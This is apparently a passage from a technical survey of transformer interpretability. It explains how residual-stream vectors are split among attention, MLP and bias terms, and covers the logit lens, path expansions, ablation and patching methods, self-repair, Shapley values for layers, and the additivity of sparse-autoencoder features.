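Mickus and colleagues carried out the most detailed division of this kind on BERT. They grouped the terms by type rather than by layer and wrote each token's vector as

$$e = i + h + f + c$$

Here $i$ comes from the input embedding, $h$ from all the attention blocks and $f$ from all the MLP blocks, while $c$ collects the biases and the mean shifts from normalization. BERT normalizes the stream after every addition, so the terms aren't the blocks' raw outputs. The input term, for instance, passes through all 24 normalizations of the 12-layer model, each with its own standard deviation $s_\lambda$ and learned weights $g_\lambda$:

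$$i = \frac{g_1 \odot g_2 \odot \cdots \odot g_{24}}{s_1\, s_2 \cdots s_{24}} \odot x_0$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A block's output goes through only the normalizations above it. With these factors included, the sum is exact, and Mickus and colleagues confirmed that it matches BERT's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

Projection share was introduced to compare the terms. The input had the largest share at first, but this fell to 0.045 by the last layer. Attention's average share was at most 0.3 at every layer, while the MLPs' share was at least 0.4 in most layers. The bias term was surprisingly large. It made up as much as 23% of the output vector and was the largest term at layer 11.

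That last figure is a reason to distrust the others as measures of importance. The bias term varies little from token to token compared with the other terms, so much of its share reflects an offset shared by most vectors. Part of the other terms' shares may also come from pointing along this offset. Subtracting the average vector before computing shares would at least separate the offset from what distinguishes one token from another. Because of the order of the blocks, each layer's MLP output also passes through one fewer normalization than its attention output, as Mickus and colleagues point out, and this probably affects their relative sizes.

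They also tested how well different terms predict a hidden word, the task BERT was trained on. They used either BERT's own readout or a new linear readout that they trained for each combination of terms.

| Terms | Accuracy with BERT's readout | Accuracy with a new readout |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.4% | 53.8% |
| Attention | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Bias | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| MLP + bias | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| All four | 57.3% | 55.7% |

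The MLP term has the largest projection share at most layers, but BERT's own readout predicts the word from this term alone with only 1.4% accuracy, compared with about 6% for always guessing "the". Adding the bias term raises accuracy to 48.8%, even though the bias term contains very little information about the word. The new readout shows that the MLP term does contain this information. The bias term probably helps BERT's readout by cancelling a large offset in the MLP term.

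On another task, choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, attention alone scored 66.7%, MLPs alone 64.6%, and the full vector 66.0%. Which term matters most therefore depends on the task.

Mickus and colleagues question whether studying attention alone can explain transformers when attention accounts for only 30% of the vector. That figure leaves out everything the MLP blocks compute from the information attention supplies, so it doesn't support their doubt, though the doubt is reasonable.

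### Does the split describe the sentence or the model?

Mickus and a new co-author later questioned how much such divisions explain. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, trained translation models from Russian, from Slavic languages, from Indo-European languages and from many languages into English. They trained the Russian model three times with different random starting weights. They then divided the decoder's vectors into terms for the target-language input, attention to the source sentence, attention to the translation so far, MLPs and biases. Instead of projection share, they used its two ingredients separately: the length of each term relative to the full vector, and the cosine between the two. (Multiplying them gives the projection share.)

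These numbers correlated well with a model's overall translation quality but were less informative about the quality of individual sentences. Variation among the three Russian models could also exceed variation among models trained for different translation tasks. Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry reflects the particular model more than the computation for a particular sentence.

This result comes from only three training runs of translation models, but it weakens the case for generalizing from the BERT figures, which come from one pretrained model and two fine-tuned versions of it. The input and the biases already had much lower shares in the fine-tuned versions than in the pretrained one. A retrained BERT might divide its final vector differently and predict words just as well.

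*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared attention and MLP blocks in two decoders, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by how they changed *effective rank*, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. On three multiple-choice datasets, at what the paper calls the bottleneck layer, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. The signs of these changes were the same for both models on all three datasets.

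So at that layer, attention spreads the vectors out and the MLP compresses them, which a comparison of lengths would miss. But unlike projection shares, the change in rank attributed to each block depends on which update is added first. In Qwen, attention runs before the MLP, so adding its update first follows the model's actual order. Pythia models run both blocks of a layer on the same input, so no block reads the intermediate vector "after attention".

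### The logit lens reads partial sums

Instead of measuring each update, one can add the updates up to some layer and ask what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual scores. If the normalization scale were the same at every layer, the change in the readout across a layer would equal that layer's direct logit attribution.

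Because the scale changes, the two methods can disagree about whether an update raised or lowered a token's lead. In the two-dimensional example, the partial sums are (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2). After normalization, "park" leads "stand" by 4.1 to 1 at the embedding and by 2.8 to 1 after the update (3, 1), and the two are level at the end. The lens therefore shows the lead of "park" shrinking at that update, while in direct logit attribution the same update adds 2 to the lead. Both results are correct, because the raw gap grew from 1 to 3 but the size of the stream, which normalization divides by, grew by a larger factor.

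Intermediate layers also don't have to store information in the form that the unembedding matrix reads. If the lens doesn't show the food feature at layer 6, the feature may be absent, or it may lie along a direction that later layers still have to convert. A *tuned lens* reduces this problem by learning a separate correction for each layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses one to address a bias in the scores of early-layer heads. A learned correction can go too far, however, by performing some of the computation that later layers would have done.

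*Contrastive Projection* (2026) improves the plain lens more simply, by subtracting the readout for one prompt from the readout for a closely matched prompt, which cancels whatever the two share. One case compares "hot dog" with "cold dog". In Phi-2, "fried" enters the top ranks of the difference at layer 4, where the MLP writes it. In all three models tested, attention in later layers then carries food content to the position where the model makes its prediction. It arrives there from layer 5 in Phi-2, layer 12 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 14 in Pythia-1.4B.

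The study also trained a linear classifier on nouns that clearly name foods or animals. In each model, it classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as a food and the "dog" of "cold dog" as an animal. The classifier had to choose one of the two, so this result shows only that the vector for the "dog" of "hot dog" lies closer to foods than to animals. Together with the lens results, it is evidence that the models do form a food feature at "hot dog". The order of the steps also fits the compositional account, in which a block forms the feature at the noun and attention then moves it from there.

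### Dividing by token instead of by layer

The final vector at one position also depends on every earlier token, so one can ask how much came from "hot" and how much from "dog", whichever layers were involved. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, keep a separate vector for each source token $k$ at every layer $\ell$ and position $i$, plus one for biases:

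$$x_{\ell,i} = \sum_{k\le i} x_{\ell,i,k} + b_{\ell,i}$$

At the start, each position contains only its own token. The method then passes the separate vectors through each block:

1. It divides every piece by the normalization scale of the *full* vector, so that the pieces still add up.
2. It holds the attention weights fixed, so that attention acts on each piece separately.
3. It replaces each MLP neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's actual input, $\sigma(z) = \sigma'(z_0)\,z + \text{intercept}$. The slope applies to every piece, and the intercept goes into the bias vector.

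At the actual input, the tangent line and the activation function have the same value, so the sum is exact. How it is divided among tokens still depends on a convention, which matters most when a neuron combines features. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ at "hot dog", each word gets 1, the same as multiplying each feature by its gradient, and the bias gets −1. For a neuron that computes $\min(1, a+b)$, which either word alone could activate, the slope is 0. Both words therefore get 0 and the bias gets the entire output, even though the neuron would output 0 without the words.

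To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the final scores and calculate how much the log probability of the next word falls. They applied this to OPT-125M, a small decoder, on news and other text. The resulting importance values correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients, the two common measures of token importance. Among attention weights, those in the first layer agreed best with these values, probably because in later layers each position contains a mixture of tokens.

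In their regressions, the best predictor of a word's importance was collocation, meaning how strongly two words tend to occur together, followed by grammatical dependencies and references to the same thing. This fits the idea that a model can treat "hot dog" as a familiar pair without using the meanings of its parts. But subtracting a token's contribution leaves the attention weights and slopes as they were when the token was present, so the measure doesn't predict what would happen if someone deleted the word from the text.

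*DePass* (2025) extends the idea from input tokens to other components of the hidden state, and passes each component through the attention, MLP and normalization steps of every later layer. Gated MLPs multiply two vectors computed from the residual stream, so any such method also needs a rule for dividing the product among the components.

### The term that belongs to both blocks

Dividing by token leaves open which layer deserves the credit. The difficulty already appears within a single layer. Hold the attention weights, normalization scales and MLP slopes fixed at their values for one input, and leave out constant terms. The attention block is then a matrix $A$ and the MLP block a matrix $M$. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, writes the layer's effect on a vector $v$ as

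$$(I+M)(I+A)\,v = v + Av + Mv + MAv$$

The first three terms are the original vector, which passes through unchanged, the attention block's output, and the MLP's response to the original vector. The last term, $MAv$, is the MLP's response to the attention block's output. If attention supplies "hot" and the MLP writes the food feature, the part of the food vector that depends on "hot" is in $MAv$, which would vanish if either block were removed.

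A one-dimensional example shows how the choice affects the result. Let $v = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $M = 0.4$, so the layer turns 1 into 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1. The 1.1 that it adds can go to the two blocks in several ways:

| Rule | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit $MAv$ to the block that wrote it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Credit $MAv$ to the block that supplied its input | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
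| Split $MAv$ equally | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Remove one block and measure the loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Attention is less important than the MLP under the rule that credits the writer, and more important under the other rules. The sum of updates in the identity for $x_L$ follows the writer rule, because it counts $MAv$, which depends on both blocks, as part of the MLP's update, $Mv + MAv$. Direct logit attribution and projection shares therefore follow it too. The rule is consistent, but it systematically favours the last block in a chain.

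In models that run attention and the MLP on the same input, such as Phi-2 and Pythia, $MAv$ doesn't occur within a layer. With two or more layers it still appears, because each layer's attention output is part of the input to the next layer's MLP.

### How many paths there are

Multiplying out all the layers in this way gives a sum over *paths*, where each path is a sequence of blocks that a signal passes through from the input to the output. Elhage and colleagues used this path expansion to analyse small models without MLP blocks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applied a partial expansion to a transformer with two attention blocks and two MLP blocks. Counting every block's output as an input to each later block and to the unembedding gives 15 connections. The second attention block's output splits into three parts, one for each earlier output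 that the block moved, which raises the number of terms reaching the unembedding from five to seven.

A full expansion grows exponentially. In each layer, a path can bypass both blocks, go through attention only, go through the MLP only, or go through both. For 32 layers, this gives

$$4^{32} = 2^{64} \approx 1.8\times 10^{19}$$

paths. There are about $1.9\times10^{15}$ if both blocks read the same input, and about 4.3 billion if each layer counts as a single unit. Treating 32 heads per layer separately raises the number to about $10^{58}$, without counting the different positions that each head can read from.

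A signal may shrink each time it passes through a block, but there are so many long paths that their combined contribution could still be large. Suppose each of the 64 blocks passes on a signal at a tenth of its strength. A path through five blocks then has a strength of only 0.00001, but there are 7.6 million such paths, so their strengths sum to 76. The 64 paths through a single block sum to only 6.4. These totals assume that all the contributions point the same way. In a real model many would cancel, and the amount of cancellation has to be measured.

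### Exact sums over groups of paths

Shu sorts the paths into four groups instead of listing them: those that bypass all the blocks, those through attention only, those through MLPs only, and mixed paths. To find each group's contribution, Shu computes how a small change inside the model affects the output with everything intact, with all the attention updates blocked, with all the MLP updates blocked, and with both blocked. If $T$ is the effect with everything intact and the subscripts show what is blocked, the mixed paths contribute

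$$T - T_{\mathrm{attn}} - T_{\mathrm{MLP}} + T_{\mathrm{both}}$$

This partition has the same form as the four-case test for whether two features combine. The four groups add up exactly, but with 32 layers, all but about one in two billion paths are mixed, so most of the difficulty falls into one group.

Shu measures cancellation by squaring the sum of the groups' contributions and dividing the result by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 2 for two equal contributions, 0 for two that cancel exactly, and 1 on average for random signs. In the example with final vector (2, 2), the updates reinforce one another in the score of "stand", where the ratio is 2, but the same updates partly cancel in the projection shares, where it is 0.89.

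Shu applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts about two people and their attributes. The change was a vector representing how the two attributes were related, added at the token the question was about. The average ratio was below 1 in both models. Attention-only paths tended to oppose mixed paths, and bypass paths tended to oppose MLP-only paths.

Most of this cancellation has little to do with the relation. In a fresh sample of 256 pairs of names, the ratio for the relation was only 0.03 lower than for random vectors in Qwen, and 0.05 lower in Llama. The differences grew to 0.11 and 0.17 when Shu separated a selected group of neurons in the last MLP from the rest, although the models, inputs and total effects stayed the same.

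The amount of cancellation therefore depends partly on how we group the units. If ten units contribute +1 each and four contribute −1 each, the ratio is 36/14, or about 2.6, for the individual units. If we first add up the positive units and the negative units separately, it is 36/116, or about 0.3. Shu found this effect in an image classifier, where the ratio for small changes to the background was 9.3 over 512 separate channels but 0.91 after grouping the channels by the sign of their output weights.

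*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measures each path's contribution using slopes at a series of inputs rather than at a single one. The method moves gradually from a baseline input to the actual one, multiplies the derivatives along each path at every step, and averages the products. The contributions of all the paths sum to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and actual inputs. The algorithm can find the strongest paths without listing the rest, and it worked on a 12-layer network of simple neurons that has about $10^{28}$ paths.

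They also tested a 12-block transformer that classifies images. They chose two blocks and sorted the paths by whether each path went through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each block. For images of pill bottles, nearly all the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks 1 and 10. With blocks 1 and 5, the largest contribution came from paths that bypassed the heads in block 1 but went through those in block 5. Paths through heads in both blocks had a small total because large positive and negative contributions cancelled. A single net score for each head would hide this cancellation.

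Under this method, the contributions of all the routes through any one layer sum to the whole output difference. The scores of different layers can't be added together, because a path through heads in both block 1 and block 5 counts towards both. The results also depend on the baseline. Liu and colleagues used the average image for the transformer, and they stress that different baselines measure different things. In a small digit classifier, the strongest paths were mostly the same with a black, grey, white or average image. A sentence like "She bought a hot dog" has no obvious blank version to use as a baseline. Comparing it with "She bought a big dog" would measure what "hot" contributes, while comparing it with a vector of zeros would mix that contribution with everything the model does for any sentence.

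## Measuring a layer by removing or changing it

Projection shares and direct logit attribution describe a single run of the model, so they can't show what the model would have done without a particular layer. To find out, researchers change something inside the network, run the rest of it, and compare the new output with the original.

### What each method changes

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What the result means |
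|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | One block's update becomes a vector of zeros | The prompt, the weights and everything computed earlier | How much the output depends on the block writing anything at all |
| Mean ablation | The update becomes its average over many prompts | The same | How much the output depends on what the block writes for this prompt in particular |
| Layer skipping | The stream passes a whole layer unchanged | The same | How much the output depends on the layer's attention and MLP blocks together |
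| Activation patching | An activation takes the value it had on another prompt | The same | How much of the difference between the two prompts' outputs passes through that activation |
| Integrated gradients | The inputs of a function move gradually from a baseline to their actual values | The function itself | How much each input adds to the difference between the two outputs |

In the first four methods, every block above the change runs again on the altered stream. Skipping a layer therefore differs from removing its two blocks one at a time. If only the attention block is removed, the MLP block still runs, but on an input it would not normally receive.

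The result of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a block writes (3, 1) at the "dog" of "hot dog" and (3, 0) at the "dog" of "big dog". Zero ablation removes the whole "hot dog" update, including the 3 that doesn't depend on "hot". Patching in the update from "big dog" removes only (0, 1), the part due to "hot". If the two phrases are equally common, mean ablation replaces the update with (3, 0.5), which removes half of that part.

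Zero may look like a neutral replacement, but it often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements as true or false, and placed different ablations on one scale. They paired each statement with another that has the opposite truth value. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the original and $a'$ on its partner, setting the neuron to $v$ is a *dose* of

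$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two statements' values, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4, which makes the statement look far more false than a false one. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +4, so it strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but individual pairs can receive doses far from 0 if the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements.

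Integrated gradients doesn't remove anything. Like the path method of Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, it averages the slopes of the output $f$ on the way from a baseline $x^0$ to the actual input $x$, but it gives one contribution per input instead of one per path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_d = (x_d - x^0_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\big(x^0 + \alpha\,(x - x^0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The contributions sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, and an input whose effect has levelled off at $x$ can still get credit.

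Here too, the result depends on the baseline. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied the method to each layer of BERT and checked whether contributions computed separately for attention and the MLP combined to match those for the whole layer. The attention baseline affected the match most. One of the best baselines set every token to the vector of the token whose output they were explaining. But that token's baseline is then its actual value, so its own contribution is zero by construction, and they had to estimate it another way.

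### Direct effects and effects through later layers

An ablation measures an update's *total effect*, which includes the effect of any resulting changes in later blocks. Removing the update only from the final vector measures its *direct effect*. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the effect through later layers.

In the earlier example with the embedding (1, 0) and the updates (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the final normalization makes the two direct effects very different. Deleting (3, 1) leaves the normalized readout along (0, 1) at 1, but deleting (−2, 1) leaves (4, 1), whose normalized readout is about 0.34.

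| Method | Update (3, 1) | Update (−2, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the scale at 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Delete one update and normalize again | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, with both updates growing from zero together | −0.26 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The shares are equal only when the scale is frozen, because (3, 1) also lengthens the vector, which shrinks the readout, while (−2, 1) shortens the vector. Integrated gradients gives (3, 1) a negative contribution, although deleting it leaves the readout unchanged. Patching in (3, 0) for (3, 1) makes the final vector (2, 1) and lowers the readout to 0.63, so the part of the update that depends on "hot" does matter.

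All these figures assume that the second block writes (−2, 1) regardless of what the first block does. If the second block instead writes this update only when the second coordinate of its input is positive, removing the first update changes the result. The second block's input is then (1, 0), so it writes nothing and the readout falls from 1 to 0. In this case, the first update has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1, all through the second block.

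### Small changes that matter

Removing layers one at a time is slow, so many studies estimate a layer's relevance from how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer, averaged over tokens. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this score can be arbitrarily close to zero for a layer that is essential to the model.

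Their proof covers any labelled dataset without repeated inputs. For any positive score, however small, they construct a transformer that answers every example correctly and has one layer with exactly that score, the lowest in the model. Removing this layer reduces accuracy to zero. The construction needs later layers to amplify this layer's small change and the other layers to make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

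A later neuron can amplify a small change made by a layer. Suppose a layer adds 0.01 in a new direction to a stream of length 1, so its score is about 0.00005. If a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(200z - 1)$, where $z$ is the stream's coordinate in that direction, removing the layer changes the neuron's output from 1 to 0.

The proof shows only that such models can exist. To test the score in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including general text, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The correlation between a layer's score and the accuracy lost by removing it was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. OLMo's layer 16 had a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

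They also report that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is less bad than it sounds, because a random ranking of 28 layers would misplace 96.4% of them on average, and even a good measure would often be off by a place or two. Their figure of 53.6% for substantial errors is more informative. The correlations might also have been higher if they had included the first two and last two layers, which they left out as obviously important.

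Removal tests also show that a layer's importance depends on the task, which the cosine score largely doesn't measure. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but only 1% on a coding one. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the same mathematics dataset and lowered it by 6% on the coding one.

Hinostroza and colleagues then removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing what to remove by its measured effect on each task's training examples. Average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 70.0% to 67.5%, compared with 59.5% when they chose by cosine similarity. The comparison favours their method because it selects layers by the same kind of score used to judge the result. Their method also took 4.6 hours on average, while the cosine method took about nine minutes. After brief retraining, the difference in accuracy between the two methods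 nearly disappeared, so a layer that is important to a trained model may still be easy to replace.

The length of a layer's update is a somewhat better guide to the damage from removing the layer in one small model. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed components from two models with under a billion parameters that combine attention with other ways of moving information between positions. The correlation between a layer's relative update norm and the accuracy lost on two sets of exam-style questions was 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B. In the Qwen model, the first layer had by far the largest relative norm and was the second most harmful to remove. The model has only 24 layers, so this one layer may account for much of the correlation. A measure based on how much the logit lens's predictions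 changed had almost no correlation with the damage in either model.

The conclusion can also depend on the output measure. The Qwen model has 6 layers with standard attention and 18 without it. Removing either group reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to about chance. But removing the 18 layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to about 268,000, while removing the 6 standard-attention layers raised it to 625.

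Borobia and colleagues also report that removing six random layers gave an average perplexity 66 times as high as removing the six attention layers. That average comes almost entirely from one of five trials, which removed the first layer. In the other four, perplexity averaged 350, which is lower than after removing the attention layers.

### When other components compensate

A layer can also appear unimportant because others compensate when it is removed, which is called *self-repair*. The example with (3, 1) is a simple case. Deleting that update halves the final scale from 2 to 1, which doubles what the other update adds to the readout. The readout stays at 1 even though no block has changed what it writes.

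*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave early evidence that blocks themselves can compensate for a removed layer. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also had a counterbalancing effect. These effects were surprising because they appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages models to have backups by switching off random units during training.

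Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary text. Self-repair usually restored only part of the head's contribution, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had supplied. They identified two causes: the change in the final normalization scale, and a small set of neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes and erase less when the head is removed.

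The best-known case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups did much of the repair.

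Removing single heads from the intact model is a poor way to find backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablations and 50% by chance. They also tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads.

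The method's value for other mechanisms is less clear. Gong and colleagues stress that its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing has to switch on for self-repair to happen. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right answer, "true" or "false". They changed the dose to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the right answer. For 68 of these units, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

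$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For 52 of the 68 units, $\gamma$ was negative, so the unit counteracts whatever the core neurons write. Suppose such a unit has an own term of 0.2 and $\gamma = -0.5$. In the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, it contributes −0.3 and slightly weakens the right answer. With the core signal removed ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes 0.2. With the signal reversed ($\lambda = -1$), the core neurons favor the wrong answer and the unit contributes 0.7 toward the right one. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, although the change in its contribution can look like a backup switching on.

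The lines predicted held-out doses fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a short range, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected the units for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, so the share with a negative $\gamma$ may be different in the rest of the network.

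Their account also fits much of what happens in GPT-2. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-completion circuit followed the rule, all with a negative $\gamma$. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads. Those backups already helped a little in the intact model, which is consistent with a negative $\gamma$ if their own term is large enough to outweigh it.

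Both newer studies found that normalization accounts for only a minor part of the compensation. It explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined, and the backups that Gong and colleagues studied still grew about 80% as much when the normalization scales were frozen.

### Redundant layers and jointly necessary ones

Suppose two layers, A and B, together raise the score of "stand" by 2. They may be redundant, so that either alone would raise it by 2, or jointly necessary, so that neither raises it without the other. Layers are jointly necessary when, for example, attention brings in "hot" and an MLP block uses it to write the food feature.

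| | Redundant | Jointly necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither layer | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only, or B only | 2 | 0 |
| Score with both | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from removing A, or B, from the full model | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from adding A, or B, to a model with neither | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each layer | 1 | 1 |

As with individual features, removing layers one at a time gives the redundant layers no credit and gives the jointly necessary layers a total of twice their combined effect. Gong and colleagues' method detects the redundancy, because removing B has no effect while A is present but has an effect of 2 once A is gone.

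Patching in both directions can also distinguish redundant layers from jointly necessary ones. Copying layer A's update from a failed run into a successful one tests whether A is necessary, and copying it from a successful run into a failed one tests whether A is sufficient. If the layers are redundant, only the second patch changes the outcome. If they are jointly necessary, only the first does.

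The Shapley value, the average over all orders that split the credit between "hot" and "dog", extends to any number of layers. For a model with $L$ layers, where $v(S)$ is the score when only the layers in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(L - |S| - 1)!}{L!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

According to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), Shapley values are the only way to divide credit among layers that has all four of these properties: the values sum to the total, interchangeable layers get equal credit, a layer that never changes the score gets none, and when two scores are added, each layer's values for them are added too. In the example with final vector (2, 2), the Shapley values are about 0.17 for (3, 1) and 0.83 for (−2, 1), if the embedding is always present.

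Each layer's Shapley value is 1 in both columns of the table, so these values alone can't distinguish redundant layers from jointly necessary ones. The four-case test used for "hot" and "dog" does distinguish them, giving −2 for the redundant layers and 2 for the jointly necessary ones.

*All for 1-Bit* (2026) explains that when a model is compressed, later layers may amplify, suppress or compensate for an error in an earlier layer. If the errors from compressing each layer simply added up, testing each layer separately would give its Shapley value. Hinostroza and colleagues likewise found that when they removed layers one after another, each removal could make another layer more or less important.

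Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with 32 layers has $2^{32}$, or 4,294,967,296, subsets. At one second per subset, testing them all would take about 136 years. Sampling random orders of the layers gives an estimate, but each order still requires 33 evaluations, and each evaluation has to cover enough text to be reliable.

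A second problem is that most of these subsets leave the model badly broken. Half of the weight in a layer's Shapley value comes from subsets with at most 15 of the other 31 layers. When Borobia and colleagues removed 18 random layers from their 24-layer Qwen model, its average perplexity rose from 7.6 to about 1.7 million. A layer's contribution to such a damaged model probably has little to do with its role in the intact one. *All for 1-Bit* uses a milder intervention that keeps every layer in place but shrinks the internal width of those treated as missing.

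### Do the effects of dictionary features add up?

An SAE reconstructs a vector by adding features, but the layers above it are nonlinear, so the effect of removing two features together may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement, factual recall and name completion.

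For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and position, and kept or removed each one at random. The rest of the activation stayed the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They ran the remaining layers for 384 random subsets $S$ of kept features and recorded a score $g(S)$, such as the lead of the correct verb. They then used 256 of the subsets to fit a simple sum,

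$$g(S) \approx c + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

and measured how much of the variation in the other 128 it failed to explain.

At the main layer tested in each model, the median unexplained share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and task, so a sum describes the joint effects of these features quite well. Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 cases, but the average rank correlation was already 0.978 and rose only to 0.996.

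These results don't show that the losses from removing features one at a time can be added up. The effects $\theta_i$ come from a fit to many combinations, and each is an average over cases where other features are missing. Suppose the score is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the separate losses add up to 2. The fit instead gives each feature an effect of 0.5. These effects correctly predict the loss from removing both features, but the fit leaves a third of the variation in the score unexplained.

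To test whether the near-additivity depends on the SAE's directions, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. The unexplained share was higher for the mixtures in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it was 12.0% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the SAE's features. The difference was tiny in a few cases, but overall the SAE's directions seem to divide the activation into parts whose effects are unusually close to additive.

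Effects were less additive in earlier layers. Across three tasks in each model, the sum of the separate effects left 11% to 28% of the variation unexplained at the earliest layer tested, and the unexplained share was lower at the last layer in eight of nine comparisons. The random mixtures usually showed the same trend, so part of the reason must be that features in late layers have fewer nonlinear blocks left to pass through. Smaller interventions also made effects more additive, as expected of a smooth function.

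Summing separate effects worked much less well for steering Llama-3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions, each for a different layer, and added various combinations of them while the model answered 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The sum of their separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. Part of the problem may be that accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so effects on the scores could add up even when effects on accuracy don't. But a direction added at layer 12 also changes the input to later blocks, so directions added there act on an already altered stream. The effects of features within one layer largely add up, but the same therefore can't be assumed for features in different layers.

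## Whether later layers build on, correct or refine earlier ones

A later layer can do at least three things with what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. It can use earlier features to compute new ones, as an MLP block does when it combines "hot" and "dog". It can cancel part of what an earlier layer wrote. Or it can leave the features alone and adjust the scores of possible next words. These three pictures, *accumulation*, *correction* and *refinement*, lead to different predictions:

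| Picture | What should change if we skip an earlier layer | Where a later update should point |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Many later updates, including those at later tokens | In new directions, or along the stream |
| Correction | The update that would have cancelled the skipped one | Against whatever it cancels |
| Refinement | The current prediction, but few later updates | Mostly along the stream |

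The compositional view needs accumulation somewhere in the network but not everywhere, and one model can do all three at different depths.

### How updates change with depth

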